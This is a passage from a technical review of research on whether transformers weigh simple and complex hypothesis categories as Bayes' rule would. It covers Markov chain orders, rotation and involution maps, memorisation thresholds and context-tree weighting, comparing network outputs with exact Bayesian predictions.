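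This looks like a training failure, because the networks had ample context and improved with more training and larger batches. A cautious Bayesian would need a slightly longer context to switch to order 3, and more training steps or a larger batch would make no difference.

The training loss suggests why the proportion of order-3 sequences matters. Using order 3 instead of order 1 saves about 41 nats over a 300-token order-3 sequence, or 0.14 nats per token. Averaged over all training sequences, the saving is 0.12 nats per token when 90% of them have order 3, but only 0.014 when 10% do. The optimum is almost the same in both cases, but at 10%, using order 3 lowers the average loss only one-ninth as much. At that proportion, a batch of 32 contains about three order-3 sequences and a batch of 64 about six. Deora and colleagues attribute the benefit of larger batches to the additional order-3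 sequences in each batch. But doubling the batch size also doubles the data used in the same number of steps, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of steadier updates from that of more data.

Such a network would seem to apply Occam's razor very strongly if judged only by its output, because it uses the simple statistics even on complex data. But weak training signals do not always favour simplicity. In Panwar and colleagues' experiment on ordinary and sparse regression, the neglected category was sparse regression, the simpler of the two.

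### Network size and architecture

The category posterior depends on the data and the prior, not on the network that approximates it, so if the preference changes with network size, at least some of the networks must be suboptimal.

Deora and colleagues varied the width (the length of the vector that represents each token) of a network with six layers and six heads. At a width of 30, the network learned bigram statistics for order-1 sequences but never learned tetragram statistics for order-3 sequences. All the wider networks learned both, and they needed less training as width increased. Networks with 8 or 12 layers showed the same trend, but less clearly. Two-layer networks also inferred the order, although their predictions on order-3 sequences were further from the tetragram frequencies.

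It is unclear whether a width of 30 is too small to represent the solution or only makes it hard to find. The two-layer construction in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* stores the current symbol and the three before it at each position, which takes only 12 numbers with a three-symbol alphabet, but it does not have to choose between orders.

In another experiment, small networks had more trouble with the simple category. Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023), in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, trained transformers on a mixture of two families of linear functions with 20 features. In the dense family, all the weights could be nonzero. In the sparse family, which is nested in the dense one, only two were, at random positions. On dense prompts, a network with 1.2 million parameters did about as well as one with 9.5 million,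 and only the smallest, with 0.2 million, fell behind. On sparse prompts, both smaller networks did much worse than the largest.

The sparse family has fewer weights to estimate, but a predictor must also identify which of 190 possible pairs of features matters. A model with limited capacity can therefore appear to prefer either family, depending on which is harder to compute.

Deora and colleagues also trained LSTMs, recurrent networks that read one token at a time and update a memory of fixed size. Large LSTMs inferred the correct order, so the preference is not unique to transformers, but they needed far more capacity than transformers did. One likely reason is that an LSTM must carry all the relevant counts forward, 81 of them for order 3, whereas a transformer can look back at the sequence. The LSTMs also used a higher learning rate and a different training schedule, so the comparison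 does not isolate the effect of architecture.

The curriculum in the regression experiment speeds up learning but does not create the preference for the simple category. Learning that category first might have caused the network to favour it, but the network reached the same preference without the curriculum, only later. The optimal predictor for the final mixture also does not depend on the order of training.

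### Unseen orders and different context lengths

A network trained on chains of orders 1 and 3 may receive prompts from chains of order 2 or 4. The ideal predictor gives those orders zero prior probability, so it still chooses between 1 and 3. Deora and colleagues ran this test on a network trained with 400-token sequences. They measured how clearly its output followed one kind of n-gram frequency using the relative gap, which is the difference between the two smallest KL divergences divided by the smallest. The table also gives a rough calculation of the exact evidence for chains with uniformly random rows in which all triples are about equally common.

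| Order of the source | Average lead in exact evidence at 300 tokens | Frequencies closest to the network's output | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 nats for order 1 | Bigram | 1.618 |
| 2 | 23 nats for order 3 | Trigram and tetragram nearly equal | 0.107 |
| 3 | 41 nats for order 3 | Tetragram | 1.074 |
| 4 | 4 nats for order 3 | Tetragram | not given |

An order-2 chain is an order-3 chain with repeated rows, so the ideal predictor would treat it as order 3 and use smoothed tetragram frequencies. Deora and colleagues interpret the small gap as a sign that the network did not strongly commit to any order.

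But the gap would be small even for a network that treated the source as order 3. On an order-2 source, trigram and tetragram frequencies estimate the same probabilities and differ only by sampling noise. At 300 tokens, the ideal smoothed prediction is about 0.043 nats from the raw tetragram frequencies and 0.057 nats from the raw trigram frequencies, a relative gap of 0.33. The network is also less accurate than the ideal predictor, which shrinks the gap further. On order-3 sequences, the ideal gap would be about 2.9, but the measured gap is 1.074, which would result if the network's errors added about 0.07 nats to each distance. Adding the same amount on order-2 prompts reduces the expected gap from 0.33 to 0.12, close to the measured 0.107.

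The result is therefore consistent with a network that used slightly inaccurate tetragram statistics, but also with the blending of partial matches described above, which would move the output towards the trigram frequencies. Measuring the distance to the smoothed tetragram prediction, instead of the raw frequencies, would help distinguish these two explanations.

For order-4 prompts, the network never produced order-4 statistics, as expected from its training. Each row of an order-3 table averages over three rows of the true order-4 table, so the order-3 table can capture only part of the chain's structure. Order 3's average lead over bigram statistics is therefore so small that the ideal predictor should rely mostly on bigram statistics for some of these prompts. The published averages, over 15 sequences from each of 250 chains, do not show whether the network did this.

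Deora and colleagues also shortened the context. On order-1 sequences, the output stayed close to the bigram frequencies at all lengths and was especially far from the tetragram frequencies in short contexts. They take this gap as further evidence of a preference for simplicity, but even a network that used only order 3 would be far from the raw tetragram frequencies, which are extreme when there is little data. After a single observation, for example, the raw frequency of the observed symbol is 1, while the correct order-3 prediction is 1/2, 0.69 nats away. The consistently small distance to the bigram frequencies is better evidence.

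In the grammar experiments, the network recognised the correct grammar type in contexts slightly shorter than the 50 tokens used in training, but did worse in very short ones. An ideal predictor would also be less certain with so little text, since the formula in the previous section gives odds of only 2 to 1 for a true simple grammar after one complete string.

### Functions outside the training mixture

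Yadlowsky and colleagues studied the limits of category selection by training networks on mixtures of dense and sparse linear functions. Their largest network did nearly as well on each family as a network trained on that family alone. This held across a range of mixture proportions, as long as neither family was too rare.

They then tested functions with an intermediate number of nonzero weights, with 16 examples in each prompt. With around four nonzero weights, the network's predictions lay between those of a network trained only on sparse functions and one trained only on dense functions. Without noise, no rule with two features can fit 16 examples from such a function, so the ideal posterior for the dense category is 1. The network therefore gave the sparse category more weight than it should have under Bayes' rule, although its error was no higher than that of the networks trained on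 only one category.

The exact-fit shortcut described earlier would have rejected the sparse category outright, so the intermediate predictions suggest that this network used a more gradual measure of fit. The network trained by Deora and colleagues may work differently.

A network trained on straight lines and cosine waves handled each well but failed on sums of the two. Its predictions were reasonable when one part dominated, but when both contributed substantially they were erratic and did not follow the examples. Neither family can produce the noiseless sums, so both have zero evidence, and Bayes' rule gives no prediction that the network could have departed from. The failure shows only that the network did not combine the two families into a new one.

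The training waves had an average frequency of 1, and fewer than one in ten million had a frequency below 0.01 or above 5, so about 100 of the billion training functions fell outside that range. The ideal predictor gives such waves a small but positive prior probability, and noiseless examples would quickly outweigh a prior penalty of ten million to one, or 16 nats. The network handled moderately rare frequencies but failed on extreme ones, where it fell short of the ideal predictor. Correcting this failure would have barely reduced the average training loss, because such functions contribute so little to it.

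Later work has mostly looked for ways around these limits. *Test time training enhances in-context learning of nonlinear functions* (2025) compared ordinary in-context learning with a method that also updates the weights at test time. In-context learning adapted well to functions like those in training, but updating the weights as well worked better when the distribution of functions changed. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) starts from a Bayesian model that gives zero posterior probability to any task outside its training set. The paper explains how an agent could still carry out such a task if a plan divides it into familiar steps, each inferred separately, although errors add up across the steps. When a Bayesian prediction does exist for a new source, a transformer's errors can be similar to those of the ideal predictor, as Feder and Urbanke found for one type of mismatch.

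### Finite sets of training tasks

When training reuses a fixed list of sources, the ideal predictor assigns probability only to the sources on that list. Suppose the list contains only the one-feature regression weights 1 and −1, and a test prompt comes from a weight of 0.5. As examples accumulate, the probability this predictor assigns to the weight 1 approaches 100%. If the predictor instead assumed a normal distribution of weights, its estimate would approach 0.5.

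*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) compared transformers with a memorizing predictor, which knows the list of weight vectors used in training, and with ridge regression, the optimal method for normally distributed weights. The problems had 8 features and up to 16 noisy examples, and the listed weight vectors were drawn from a normal distribution. Transformers trained with a short list behaved like the memorizing predictor, a result that Panwar and colleagues later replicated. With longer lists, the transformers moved towards ridge regression, even though memorizing would have given a lower training loss.

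They also increased the number of training sequences while keeping the list fixed. More data made the network more like the memorizing predictor when the list had up to 16,384 vectors, and more like ridge regression when it had 32,768 or more. The threshold was lower for a small network and rose when they made that network wider or deeper. Stronger weight decay, which penalizes large network weights, lowered the threshold but also worsened performance.

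Raventós and colleagues call the behaviour above the threshold non-Bayesian, because it is not optimal for the training distribution. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, instead treat training itself as Bayesian inference over two strategies, memorizing (M) and generalizing (G). After N training steps with D tasks, the log odds for memorizing are

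$$\eta(N, D) = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\, \Delta L(D) - \Delta K(D)^{\beta}.$$

ΔL is the amount by which memorizing lowers the average training loss. ΔK^β is the difference between the two strategies' complexities, each raised to the power β and converted to nats. Complexity is the compressed size of a strategy's code and stored data. α, β and γ are fitted to the network's behaviour. Early in training the complexity term dominates, so the network generalizes. Later the loss term can overtake it, so the network starts to memorize and loses its ability to solve new tasks. Longer lists delay this change because they take more storage and memorizing them reduces the loss by less.

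The formula closely predicted transformer outputs in regression, classification and a task of estimating the contents of urns, using only three fitted numbers for each set of 11 training runs. In regression, it explained 97% of the variation on average. Networks with wider internal layers had a smaller fitted complexity penalty and memorized more often. The measure of complexity is less well supported, because it did not explain why the networks memorized short lists in three classification settings, and Wurgaft and colleagues had to multiply the code size of the generalizing strategy by five.

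This preference for simplicity differs from one based on evidence in the context. The odds in the formula depend on the length of training and the number of tasks, so at any point in training they are the same for every prompt. A category posterior changes with the prompt, even though the network's weights stay fixed.

The two kinds of simplicity can favour opposite answers. A list of 32,768 weight vectors is complex to store, but it makes more concentrated predictions than a normal distribution over all possible vectors. If the two started with equal prior probability, a full 16-example prompt from a training task would favour the list by at least 5 nats on average, or about 150 to 1. Evidence in the context therefore favours the list, but the preference that acts during training is for ridge regression, which the networks trained by Raventós and colleagues followed at this list length.

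Researchers still disagree about what happens above the threshold. Wurgaft and colleagues dispute the claim that longer training only brings the network closer to ridge regression. In their runs, the network moved closer to both ridge regression and the memorizing predictor, but faster towards the latter. They think it would probably end up memorizing. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, instead find evidence of a limit on memorization. They trained two-layer transformers on lists of order-1 Markov chains with ten symbols. Below one threshold, the memorization circuit forms before the circuit for bigram statistics. Above it, the network learns bigram statistics first and may memorize later. They suggest that above a second, higher threshold, the network cannot store the chains reliably and so continues to generalize however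 long it trains.

The early preference for generalizing may not require a comparison of strategies. In *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, Turnbull and Simon (2026) reproduced it with kernel machines, which combine fixed features rather than learning new ones. These models learn low-degree polynomial terms first. By the time they have learned terms up to degree three, they approximate ridge regression, and with far more data they memorize the list of training tasks. On this view, the general solution is an underfitted version of the memorized one. Turnbull and Simon also made transformers memorize much later by removing higher-order statistical irregularities from the list, without changing the number of tasks. They conclude that how closely the tasks resemble a normal distribution matters, not how many there are.

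The networks trained by Deora and colleagues kept using bigrams when order-3 sequences were rare, even though the evidence in those sequences strongly favoured order 3. A preference that acts during training could also explain this result.

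## Comparisons with exact Bayesian predictions

If a network's output is close to the bigram frequencies, the network has favoured the simple category, but it may still have given that category too much or too little weight. An exact Bayesian calculation gives the correct probability of every possible next symbol at every context length, including short contexts in which the categories are almost equally probable. Comparing the network's output with these probabilities is a stricter test that can detect either error.

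Exact Bayesian predictions can be calculated only in carefully chosen problems. Dalal and colleagues use classes of functions that are small or regular enough for their members to be counted. Feder and Urbanke use Markov chains whose transition rows share some structure, and calculate the prediction numerically where no simple formula exists.

### Rotations among one-to-one maps

In the main problem that Dalal and colleagues study, a hidden function assigns a different output to each of 16 symbols, numbered 0 to 15. The simple category contains the 16 rotations, which add a fixed number to the input and wrap around after 15. The complex category contains all one-to-one maps, about 21 trillion including the rotations. Each training sequence is equally likely to come from either category and lists 15 inputs in random order, each followed by its output. The network has to predict the outputs.

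Suppose the context shows that 3 goes to 7 and 9 goes to 13. Under the simple category, the first pair has probability 1/16 and fixes the shift at 4, so the second pair is certain. Under the complex category, the first pair has probability 1/16 and the second 1/15, because one output is already taken. For k pairs that agree on a shift, the Bayes factor in favour of rotations is therefore

$$B_k = \frac{1/16}{(16-k)!/16!} = \frac{15!}{(16-k)!}.$$

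The Bayes factor in favor of the rotation category is 1, 15, 210 and 2,730 after one, two, three and four pairs. With equal priors, the category's posterior probability is 0.5, 0.938, 0.995 and 0.9996.

The two categories also make very different predictions. For a new input, the rotation category puts all its probability on one output, y\*, while the complex category divides it equally among the 16 − k unused outputs. If P is the category posterior, the Bayesian probability of y\* is

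$$q(y^*) = P + \frac{1-P}{16-k}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad P = \frac{q(y^*) - \frac{1}{16-k}}{1 - \frac{1}{16-k}}.$$

Dalal and colleagues compute the network's implied posterior for rotations by putting its probability of y\* into the second formula. After two pairs, the correct probability of y\* is 0.942, which gives a posterior of 0.938. A network that assigned y\* a probability of 0.80 would have an implied posterior of 0.78, so it would favour rotations too weakly.

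The other measure is entropy, which is high when a prediction spreads over many outputs and zero when it is certain. The exact prediction has an entropy of 2.77 bits after one pair, 0.53 after two and 0.06 after three. A predictor based only on the complex category would still have an entropy of 3.70 bits after three pairs. The entropy error is the average absolute difference between the network's entropy and the exact prediction's.

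A six-layer transformer with 2.8 million parameters had an entropy error of 0.12 bits, and its implied posterior was off by 0.04 on average. When a pair contradicted the rotation that earlier pairs suggested, the network's entropy jumped in a single step, as it should when the posterior of the simple category falls to zero.

An error of 0.12 bits does not show that the network weighs the categories gradually. The posterior is clearly intermediate only after one or two pairs, and the error is averaged over all 15 predictions. A crude rule that ignored rotations until two pairs agreed, and then treated the rotation as certain, would have an error of about 0.10 bits. Larger networks give better evidence, with errors of 0.008 bits at 25 million parameters and 0.005 at 152 million. But Dalal and colleagues also report a longer run of a 25-million-parameter network whose error was still 0.097 bits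 after 436,000 steps, about the same as the crude rule's. Precision seems to depend on details of training as well as size.

Learning was also abrupt. For 80,000 steps, the network merely avoided outputs already used, which is all the complex category requires. Then it started to recognise rotations. Training on 95% rotations at first and reducing their share to 50% over 30,000 steps made learning about five times faster.

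### The same problem with opaque symbols

In another version, Dalal and colleagues randomly reassigned the symbols' meanings in every sequence. Each sequence began with a header giving the symbols' cyclic order, so the Bayesian prediction stayed the same apart from the names. The 2.8-million-parameter network now had an entropy error of 1.28 bits, and its implied posterior was off by 0.92.

Those numbers are close to the scores of a predictor that assumes every function comes from the complex category. The table compares the measured errors for alphabets of different sizes with that predictor's errors, averaged over both categories and all predictions in a sequence. The last column is for a predictor that also recognises the identity map (rotation by zero), which it can detect without knowing the symbols' order.

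| Number of symbols | Measured error with opaque symbols (bits) | Complex category only | Complex category plus identity map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.28 | 1.28 | 1.20 |
| 32 | 1.84 | 1.78 | 1.73 |
| 64 | 2.30 | 2.29 | 2.25 |

The networks therefore behaved almost as if only the larger category existed. Increasing the size to 25, 152 and 316 million parameters lowered the error for 16 symbols only to 1.20, 1.19 and 1.17 bits. Recognising the identity map would account for most of that reduction. Training the 25-million-parameter network for 500,000 steps did not help.

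In the header experiments, a transformer could learn to translate symbols using the header, but training largely failed to combine translation with addition. Giving the 25-million-parameter network a wrong header, or none, left its error unchanged, and its attention to the header was no greater than uniform attention would produce. A transformer trained only to translate opaque symbols into numbers using the header was always correct after 1,500 steps. Another, trained to translate a symbol, add a given shift and translate back, reached only 18.6% accuracy after 150,000 steps, where guessing gives 6.25%.

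As a control, Dalal and colleagues relabelled the symbols once and kept the new labels for all sequences. The error fell to 0.009 bits, so it depends on whether each symbol keeps its meaning across sequences. This is expected if a network learns its token vectors from scratch, because the token for 7 then has no numerical meaning at the start of training. For such a network, the control is the original integer problem with the symbols renamed, so the difference between 0.009 and 0.12 bits must come from the training runs.

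The same reasoning applies to their test with multiplication, which replaced rotations with maps that multiply the numbers 1 to 16 by a constant and keep the remainder after division by 17. The error was 0.03 bits with fixed tokens and 1.17 bits with opaque ones. These maps are rotations of 16 relabelled symbols, because every number from 1 to 16 is a power of 3 in this arithmetic and multiplying two powers adds their exponents. The result confirms the effect of fixed meanings but doesn't show that the network can handle a harder operation.

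### Maps that are their own inverse

Some categories do not depend on the symbols' order. Involutions, for example, are maps in which b goes to a whenever a goes to b. Dalal and colleagues also required that no symbol go to itself. There are 2,027,025 such maps on 16 symbols, and all of them also belong to the category of one-to-one maps. To recognise one, a network only has to check whether the current input appeared earlier as an output and, if so, which input produced it. Relabelling the symbols does not affect this check.

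To make the check possible, they regularly presented an earlier output as a new input. Their worked example shows how the evidence grows:

| Pairs seen | Latest input | Bayes factor for involutions | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | New symbol | 1.07 | 0.52 |
| 2 | New symbol | 1.23 | 0.55 |
| 3 | Earlier output | 17.2 | 0.95 |
| 4 | New symbol | 20.3 | 0.95 |
| 5 | Earlier output | 244 | 0.996 |

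A pair of new symbols is slight evidence for an involution, because an involution allows fewer possible outputs. For example, after one pair, a new input has 13 possible outputs under an involution and 15 under a general one-to-one map. The evidence is much stronger when an earlier output appears as an input and maps back to its original input, because an involution makes that result certain.

The 2.8-million-parameter network had an entropy error of 0.011 bits with integer tokens and 0.009 bits with opaque symbols. Its implied posterior was off by 0.004 and 0.003, respectively. It learned smoothly, with an error of 0.058 bits after only 10,000 steps.

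This result is the strongest evidence in the paper that the network weights nested categories correctly. The implied posterior is computed only at positions where an earlier output returns as an input, and at the first of these the correct posterior is 0.55. If the network treated the involution as certain there, it would be off by 0.45. Even averaged over eight such positions, that error would be 0.056, more than ten times the reported error. The network must therefore have assigned the involution approximately the right intermediate weight.

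The tests use only equal priors and a regular order of inputs. Dalal and colleagues suggest varying both, since a network might have learned which positions to check for evidence.

### Why the 3-cycle test says little about complexity

Dalal and colleagues then compared involutions with maps made entirely of 3-cycles, in which a goes to b, b to c and c back to a. The two categories have no maps in common. With 12 symbols there are 10,395 involutions and 246,400 3-cycle maps, so a complexity penalty could in principle favour involutions.

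One well-chosen observation distinguishes an involution from a 3-cycle. If a maps to b, then b must map to a under an involution and cannot map to a under a 3-cycle, so seeing the output for b rules out one category. Before that observation, two pairs of new symbols usually favour involutions by only 10 to 9, so the difference in size between the categories has little effect in practice.

The implied posterior was off by only about 0.001, which shows that the network learned the deciding observation and used it correctly. The entropy error was larger than in the nested test, at 0.077 bits with integer tokens and 0.076 with opaque symbols. Since the category weights were nearly exact, most of this error probably comes from the predictions within each category, which Dalal and colleagues consider harder here.

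### Affine maps and the deciding statistic

Fixed meanings are not always enough. An affine map multiplies by one number and adds another, with arithmetic on 17 symbols. There are 272 such maps with a nonzero multiplier, all of them one-to-one. Two pairs are needed to determine the two numbers, so the Bayes factor is 1 after one pair and still 1 after two. It then rises to 15 after three and 210 after four, the same growth as for rotations but one pair later. (Dalal and colleagues' general formula gives 16/17 after two pairs, a discrepancy too small to affect the result.)

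With integer tokens, the small network had an entropy error of 1.11 bits, and its implied posterior was off by 0.87. A 25-million-parameter network did no better, averaging 1.12 bits over eight runs. If each sequence has 16 pairs, ignoring affine maps would give an error of about 1.20 bits, so these networks were also predicting mostly from the complex category. Polynomials of degree two to five gave errors between 1.05 and 1.42 bits. Those errors are harder to interpret because many of the polynomials are not one-to-one, so a single repeated output can rule out the larger category.

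Dalal and colleagues connect the failure to the calculation required. Checking a rotation takes one subtraction per pair, while finding an affine map's multiplier requires modular division. They do not prove that a transformer of this size cannot do this calculation. They trained for 150,000 steps without the changing mixture that had made rotations easier to learn, and even rotations had shown no progress for the first 80,000 steps. This training procedure failed, and a ninefold increase in model size did not help.

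These failures are contrary to the expected preference for simplicity. With several consistent pairs in the context, Bayes' rule overwhelmingly favours the small category, but the networks kept predicting from the large one. They had learned to track which outputs were unused but had not learned the statistic that separates the categories. In Deora and colleagues' experiments with few order-3 sequences, the networks made the opposite error and kept using bigram statistics when the evidence favoured the complex category. A network can therefore wrongly favour either the simple or the complex category, depending on which statistics it has learned to compute.

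Predicting the next symbol in a Markov chain of known order takes only one row of transition counts, but the evidence for that order depends on every row. In a theoretical construction, Deora and colleagues use one second-layer attention head per row. With their three-symbol alphabet, that requires 3 heads for order 1 and 27 for order 3. Their main trained network had only six heads per layer, so it must have distinguished the orders in some other way.

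### A hidden factorisation in Markov chains

Feder and Urbanke compare transformers with what they call informed Bayes, the Bayesian predictor for the exact distribution of sources used in training. Like the transformer, this predictor has to infer the parameters of each new sequence. Feder and Urbanke measure regret, the extra loss per token compared with a predictor that is given those parameters.

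Their simplest experiment shows that the difference between two trained networks' losses can closely match an average log Bayes factor. One network learned from coins with a bias of either 0.2 or 0.8, and another from coins with biases spread uniformly between 0 and 1. On coins with biases of 0.2 or 0.8, the first network's total loss over 256 predictions was 2.293 bits lower. For exact Bayesian predictors, the chain rule of probability makes this difference equal to the average log Bayes factor between the two categories of coin. That was 2.290 bits on the same sequences, or odds of about 4.9 to 1. However, each network was trained on only one category, so neither had to choose between them.

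The 16-symbol problem is harder. Each symbol represents a pair of hidden values, one with two possibilities and the other with eight, and each value follows its own order-1 chain. Both the transition tables and the assignment of symbols to pairs change with every sequence. The two small tables have 58 free parameters in total, while an unrestricted table for 16 symbols has 240. The factorised chains are thus a simple category nested within all 16-symbol chains, although training includes only the simple one.

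A network that fails to detect the factorisation can still predict by estimating the full table. Feder and Urbanke calculated how well an exact Bayesian predictor would do with this approach, and called this predictor unstructured Bayes. The results table shows regret after 1,024 tokens for two training runs.

| Predictor | Training sequences (millions) | Regret, run 1 (bits) | Regret, run 2 (bits) |
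|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer transformer | 6.4 | 0.143 | 0.134 |
| Two-layer transformer | 25.6 | 0.128 | 0.120 |
| Four-layer transformer | 25.6 | 0.107 | 0.056 |
| Eight-layer transformer | 25.6 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Unstructured Bayes | n/a | 0.124 | n/a |
| Informed Bayes | n/a | 0.038 | n/a |

The value for informed Bayes is close to the 0.041 bits expected from estimating 58 parameters, with each contributing half a nat divided by the number of tokens. Neither two-layer network did better than unstructured Bayes after the shorter training, and only one did slightly better after the longer training. Eight-layer networks came within about 0.002 bits of informed Bayes.

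The two-layer networks may still have used some of the factorisation, since a poor estimate that did so could have the same regret. The comparison also does not isolate depth, because the eight-layer networks were wider and had a different learning-rate schedule. The two four-layer runs produced very different results, so a single run can be misleading.

Here too the symbols change meaning in every sequence, but larger networks with more training succeeded, whereas scaling did not help with opaque rotations. This is probably because the factorisation can be inferred from the sequence. Symbols that share a hidden value have related successor frequencies, so a network can group them by comparing counts. Feder and Urbanke suggest that more layers help because the network must collect the counts, compare them, and then predict. They have not checked whether their networks work this way.

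The large networks' extra loss from having to infer the assignment is also close to the Bayesian minimum. Over 1,024 predictions, informed Bayes loses 27.5 bits more than a predictor that is given the assignment. That is nearly the 27.95 bits needed to identify one of the 259,459,200 possible assignments. Compared with informed Bayes, the eight-layer networks lost 8.5 to 9.6 more bits, and the two-layer networks with less training lost 105 to 108 more.

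The eight-layer networks' remaining error was largest at intermediate context lengths, at 0.022 to 0.025 bits per token after 256 tokens compared with about 0.002 after 1,024. Feder and Urbanke explain that after 256 tokens many assignments are still plausible, so the prediction depends on weighing them. Testing only at long contexts would have missed most of the difference from the exact Bayesian prediction.

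### Choosing among three families

Feder and Urbanke's pooled experiment requires networks to choose between families during training, which the hidden-factorisation networks never had to do. Each sequence comes from one of three families of 64-symbol chains, chosen with equal probability. Two of these families appeared earlier. In the shared-base family, every row is a distorted version of one underlying set of symbol frequencies, and in the uniform-base family, the rows have no common preference. In the third, the product family, each symbol stands for a pair of values that follow separate chains, and it stands for the same pair in every sequence.

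After four tokens, two-layer networks were on average 0.020 and 0.019 bits per token worse than the Bayesian mixture in the two runs. With the same amount of training, four-layer networks were 0.005 and 0.003 bits worse.

These close matches are only modest evidence of correct category weighting, because such short contexts contain little information about the family. Identifying one of three equally probable families takes 1.58 bits, and the first four predicted symbols supply only 0.18 bits on average. Much of the prediction therefore depends on how well the network handles each family separately. Feder and Urbanke also compare the predictors at up to 1,024 tokens, where the families are easier to tell apart, but they use only 64 sequences per family for the Bayesian values. In that comparison, four-layer networks had regrets of 0.379 and 0.375 bits, about 0.036 bits lower than two-layer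 networks.

The families also differ in ways other than complexity. The experiment tests averaging over categories, which includes the Bayesian Occam's razor as a special case, but it does not measure how strongly a network penalises the more flexible family. Feder and Urbanke point to a more direct test within the shared-base family, whose rows have a "depth" that controls how unevenly they distort the common frequencies. Feder and Urbanke expect the Bayesian posterior to favour lower depths until the counts rule them out, but they did not extract the corresponding beliefs from a trained network.

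### Predicting errors outside the training distribution

If a transformer matches exact Bayesian predictions on familiar data, this might mean only that training has fitted the loss well. Exact calculations can also provide the expected predictions for sources absent from training, provided that the Bayesian predictor gives the sequences positive probability.

In one such test, Feder and Urbanke took a network trained on product chains with a fixed assignment of 64 symbols to pairs. They then shuffled the symbols' labels. A predictor that still assumes the original assignment sees two values that appear to influence each other, but it can only model them as separate chains. Writing U and V for the current values under the old assignment, and U′ and V′ for the next ones, the loss that remains after unlimited data is

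$$R_\infty = \big[H(U' \mid U) - H(U' \mid U, V)\big] + \big[H(V' \mid V) - H(V' \mid U, V, U')\big],$$

where H is the remaining uncertainty in bits. It measures the information that is lost by predicting each value from its own past alone.

For one group of sources, the formula gives a regret of 2.237 bits per token, while the two-layer transformer's regret was 2.309 bits after 1,024 tokens. Most of this difference arises because the formula assumes an infinite sequence. Informed Bayes also had a regret of 2.299 bits at 1,024 tokens. On the same sources with their original labels, the transformer's regret was only 0.066 bits.

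The network thus kept using a simple category that the data clearly contradicted. Bayes' rule predicts this error, because unrestricted 64-symbol chains were not in the training distribution and so had zero prior probability. The opaque-rotation failure differs because the correct category supplied half of the training sequences in that case.

Any predictor that estimates the two chains separately would approach the same final loss, so agreement on that loss does not show that the network follows Bayes' rule in detail. After 32 tokens, when the way of combining evidence matters more, the two-layer network was 0.209 bits worse than informed Bayes, and four-layer networks were about 0.062 bits worse. A related test changed one or both transition tables partway through a sequence. Changing both should double the additional regret, and the measured increase was 0.350 bits against a predicted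 0.345. Feder and Urbanke note that any predictor that treats the two values separately and symmetrically would also show this doubling.

Another test depends more on what the networks learned about the relation between rows. It showed that they shared evidence between rows only when their training family made this useful. When a symbol appears for the first time, its row contains no observations. In the shared-base family, other rows still provide useful information, and at one setting informed Bayes improved on a uniform guess by 0.799 bits after 64 tokens, while the transformer improved on it by 0.793 bits. In the uniform-base family, where other rows give no information about which symbols are likely, the corresponding network improved on the uniform guess by less than 0.0005 bits.

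### Chains with variable memory

In chains of variable order, the next symbol depends on a longer history after some symbols than after others. These chains provide a much larger set of nested categories than orders 1 and 3. Kontoyiannis draws the memory as a tree, with a branch for each older symbol that matters. With two symbols and a memory of up to five symbols, 458,330 trees are possible.

Context-tree weighting, an algorithm from data compression, averages over all of them without listing them. For each string s of recent symbols, let E(s) be the evidence for the symbols that followed s if no older symbol matters. The algorithm calculates

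$$W(s) = \frac{1}{2} E(s) + \frac{1}{2} \prod_v W(vs),$$

where vs is the string extended by one older symbol v. At the maximum memory, W(s) equals E(s). With a memory of at most one symbol and uniform priors on the probabilities, W for the whole sequence is the average of the coin's and the chain's evidence from the earlier comparison. For the sequence that switched seven times in ten, remembering one symbol has a posterior probability of 0.69. For a memory of five, the algorithm repeats this comparison for longer strings, with 63 values of W at most.

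This standard version also tends to give larger trees less prior probability. With two symbols, adding a branching divides a tree's prior by four, unless the new branches reach the maximum memory, which leaves the prior unchanged. A network that matches the algorithm would therefore favour small trees partly because their prior is generally higher and partly because flexible trees spread their probability over more possible sequences. The match alone does not show how much each effect contributes.

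Transformers came close to exact Bayesian predictions before researchers described this behaviour as an in-context Occam's razor. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) trained networks on variable-order binary chains, in which each symbol depends on up to 24 preceding symbols. The largest transformers and LSTMs matched the total loss of context-tree weighting on 6,000 sequences of 256 symbols, while smaller networks did worse. The paper's broader aim was to approximate Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that averages over all computer programs and gives shorter ones more prior probability.

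Zhou, Tian and Diggavi (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Understanding Transformers' In-Context Learning...*, stress that variable-order Markov chains are substantially harder to learn than chains of fixed order because the network must also infer the structure of the memory. Transformers with two or more layers learned the task, but those with a single layer did not. An earlier workshop version, *Transformers Learn to Compress Variable-Order Markov Chains In-Context* (2024), gives a theoretical construction that closely imitates context-tree weighting, using D + 2 layers for a maximum memory of D. For long memories, this is far more than two layers, so trained networks may reach similar predictions through a shorter computation.

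These experiments are stronger than comparisons with n-gram frequencies because the benchmark averages correctly over nested structures. But a total loss combines errors in choosing the tree with errors in estimating its probabilities. It does not give a posterior for each tree the way the output formula does for rotations.

### Recovering beliefs by sampling

Predictions can also agree when the underlying beliefs differ. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (Aswadi, Ma and Wei, 2026) gives a regression example directly relevant to category choice, with a single data point that has input (1, 1) and label 1. Under one prior, both weights are normally distributed, while the other prior favours weights at or near zero. Given the data point, both priors lead to an average weight vector of (0.5, 0.5), so both predict 0 for the input (1, −1). But the first gives a distribution of answers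 with one peak, while the second concentrates probability near two separate values. Comparing average predictions, as most regression experiments do, would not distinguish them.

Researchers have proposed using predictive Monte Carlo to recover the distribution over a hidden parameter that a network's predictions imply. The network repeatedly extends a prompt by sampling from its own predictions, and the researchers estimate the parameter from each completed sequence. For a coin, this estimate is the share of ones. If the network's predictions are consistent with a single Bayesian model, the estimates from many long continuations follow that model's posterior distribution. For a prompt of 32 symbols containing 5 ones, the distribution of estimated biases closely matched the exact posterior.

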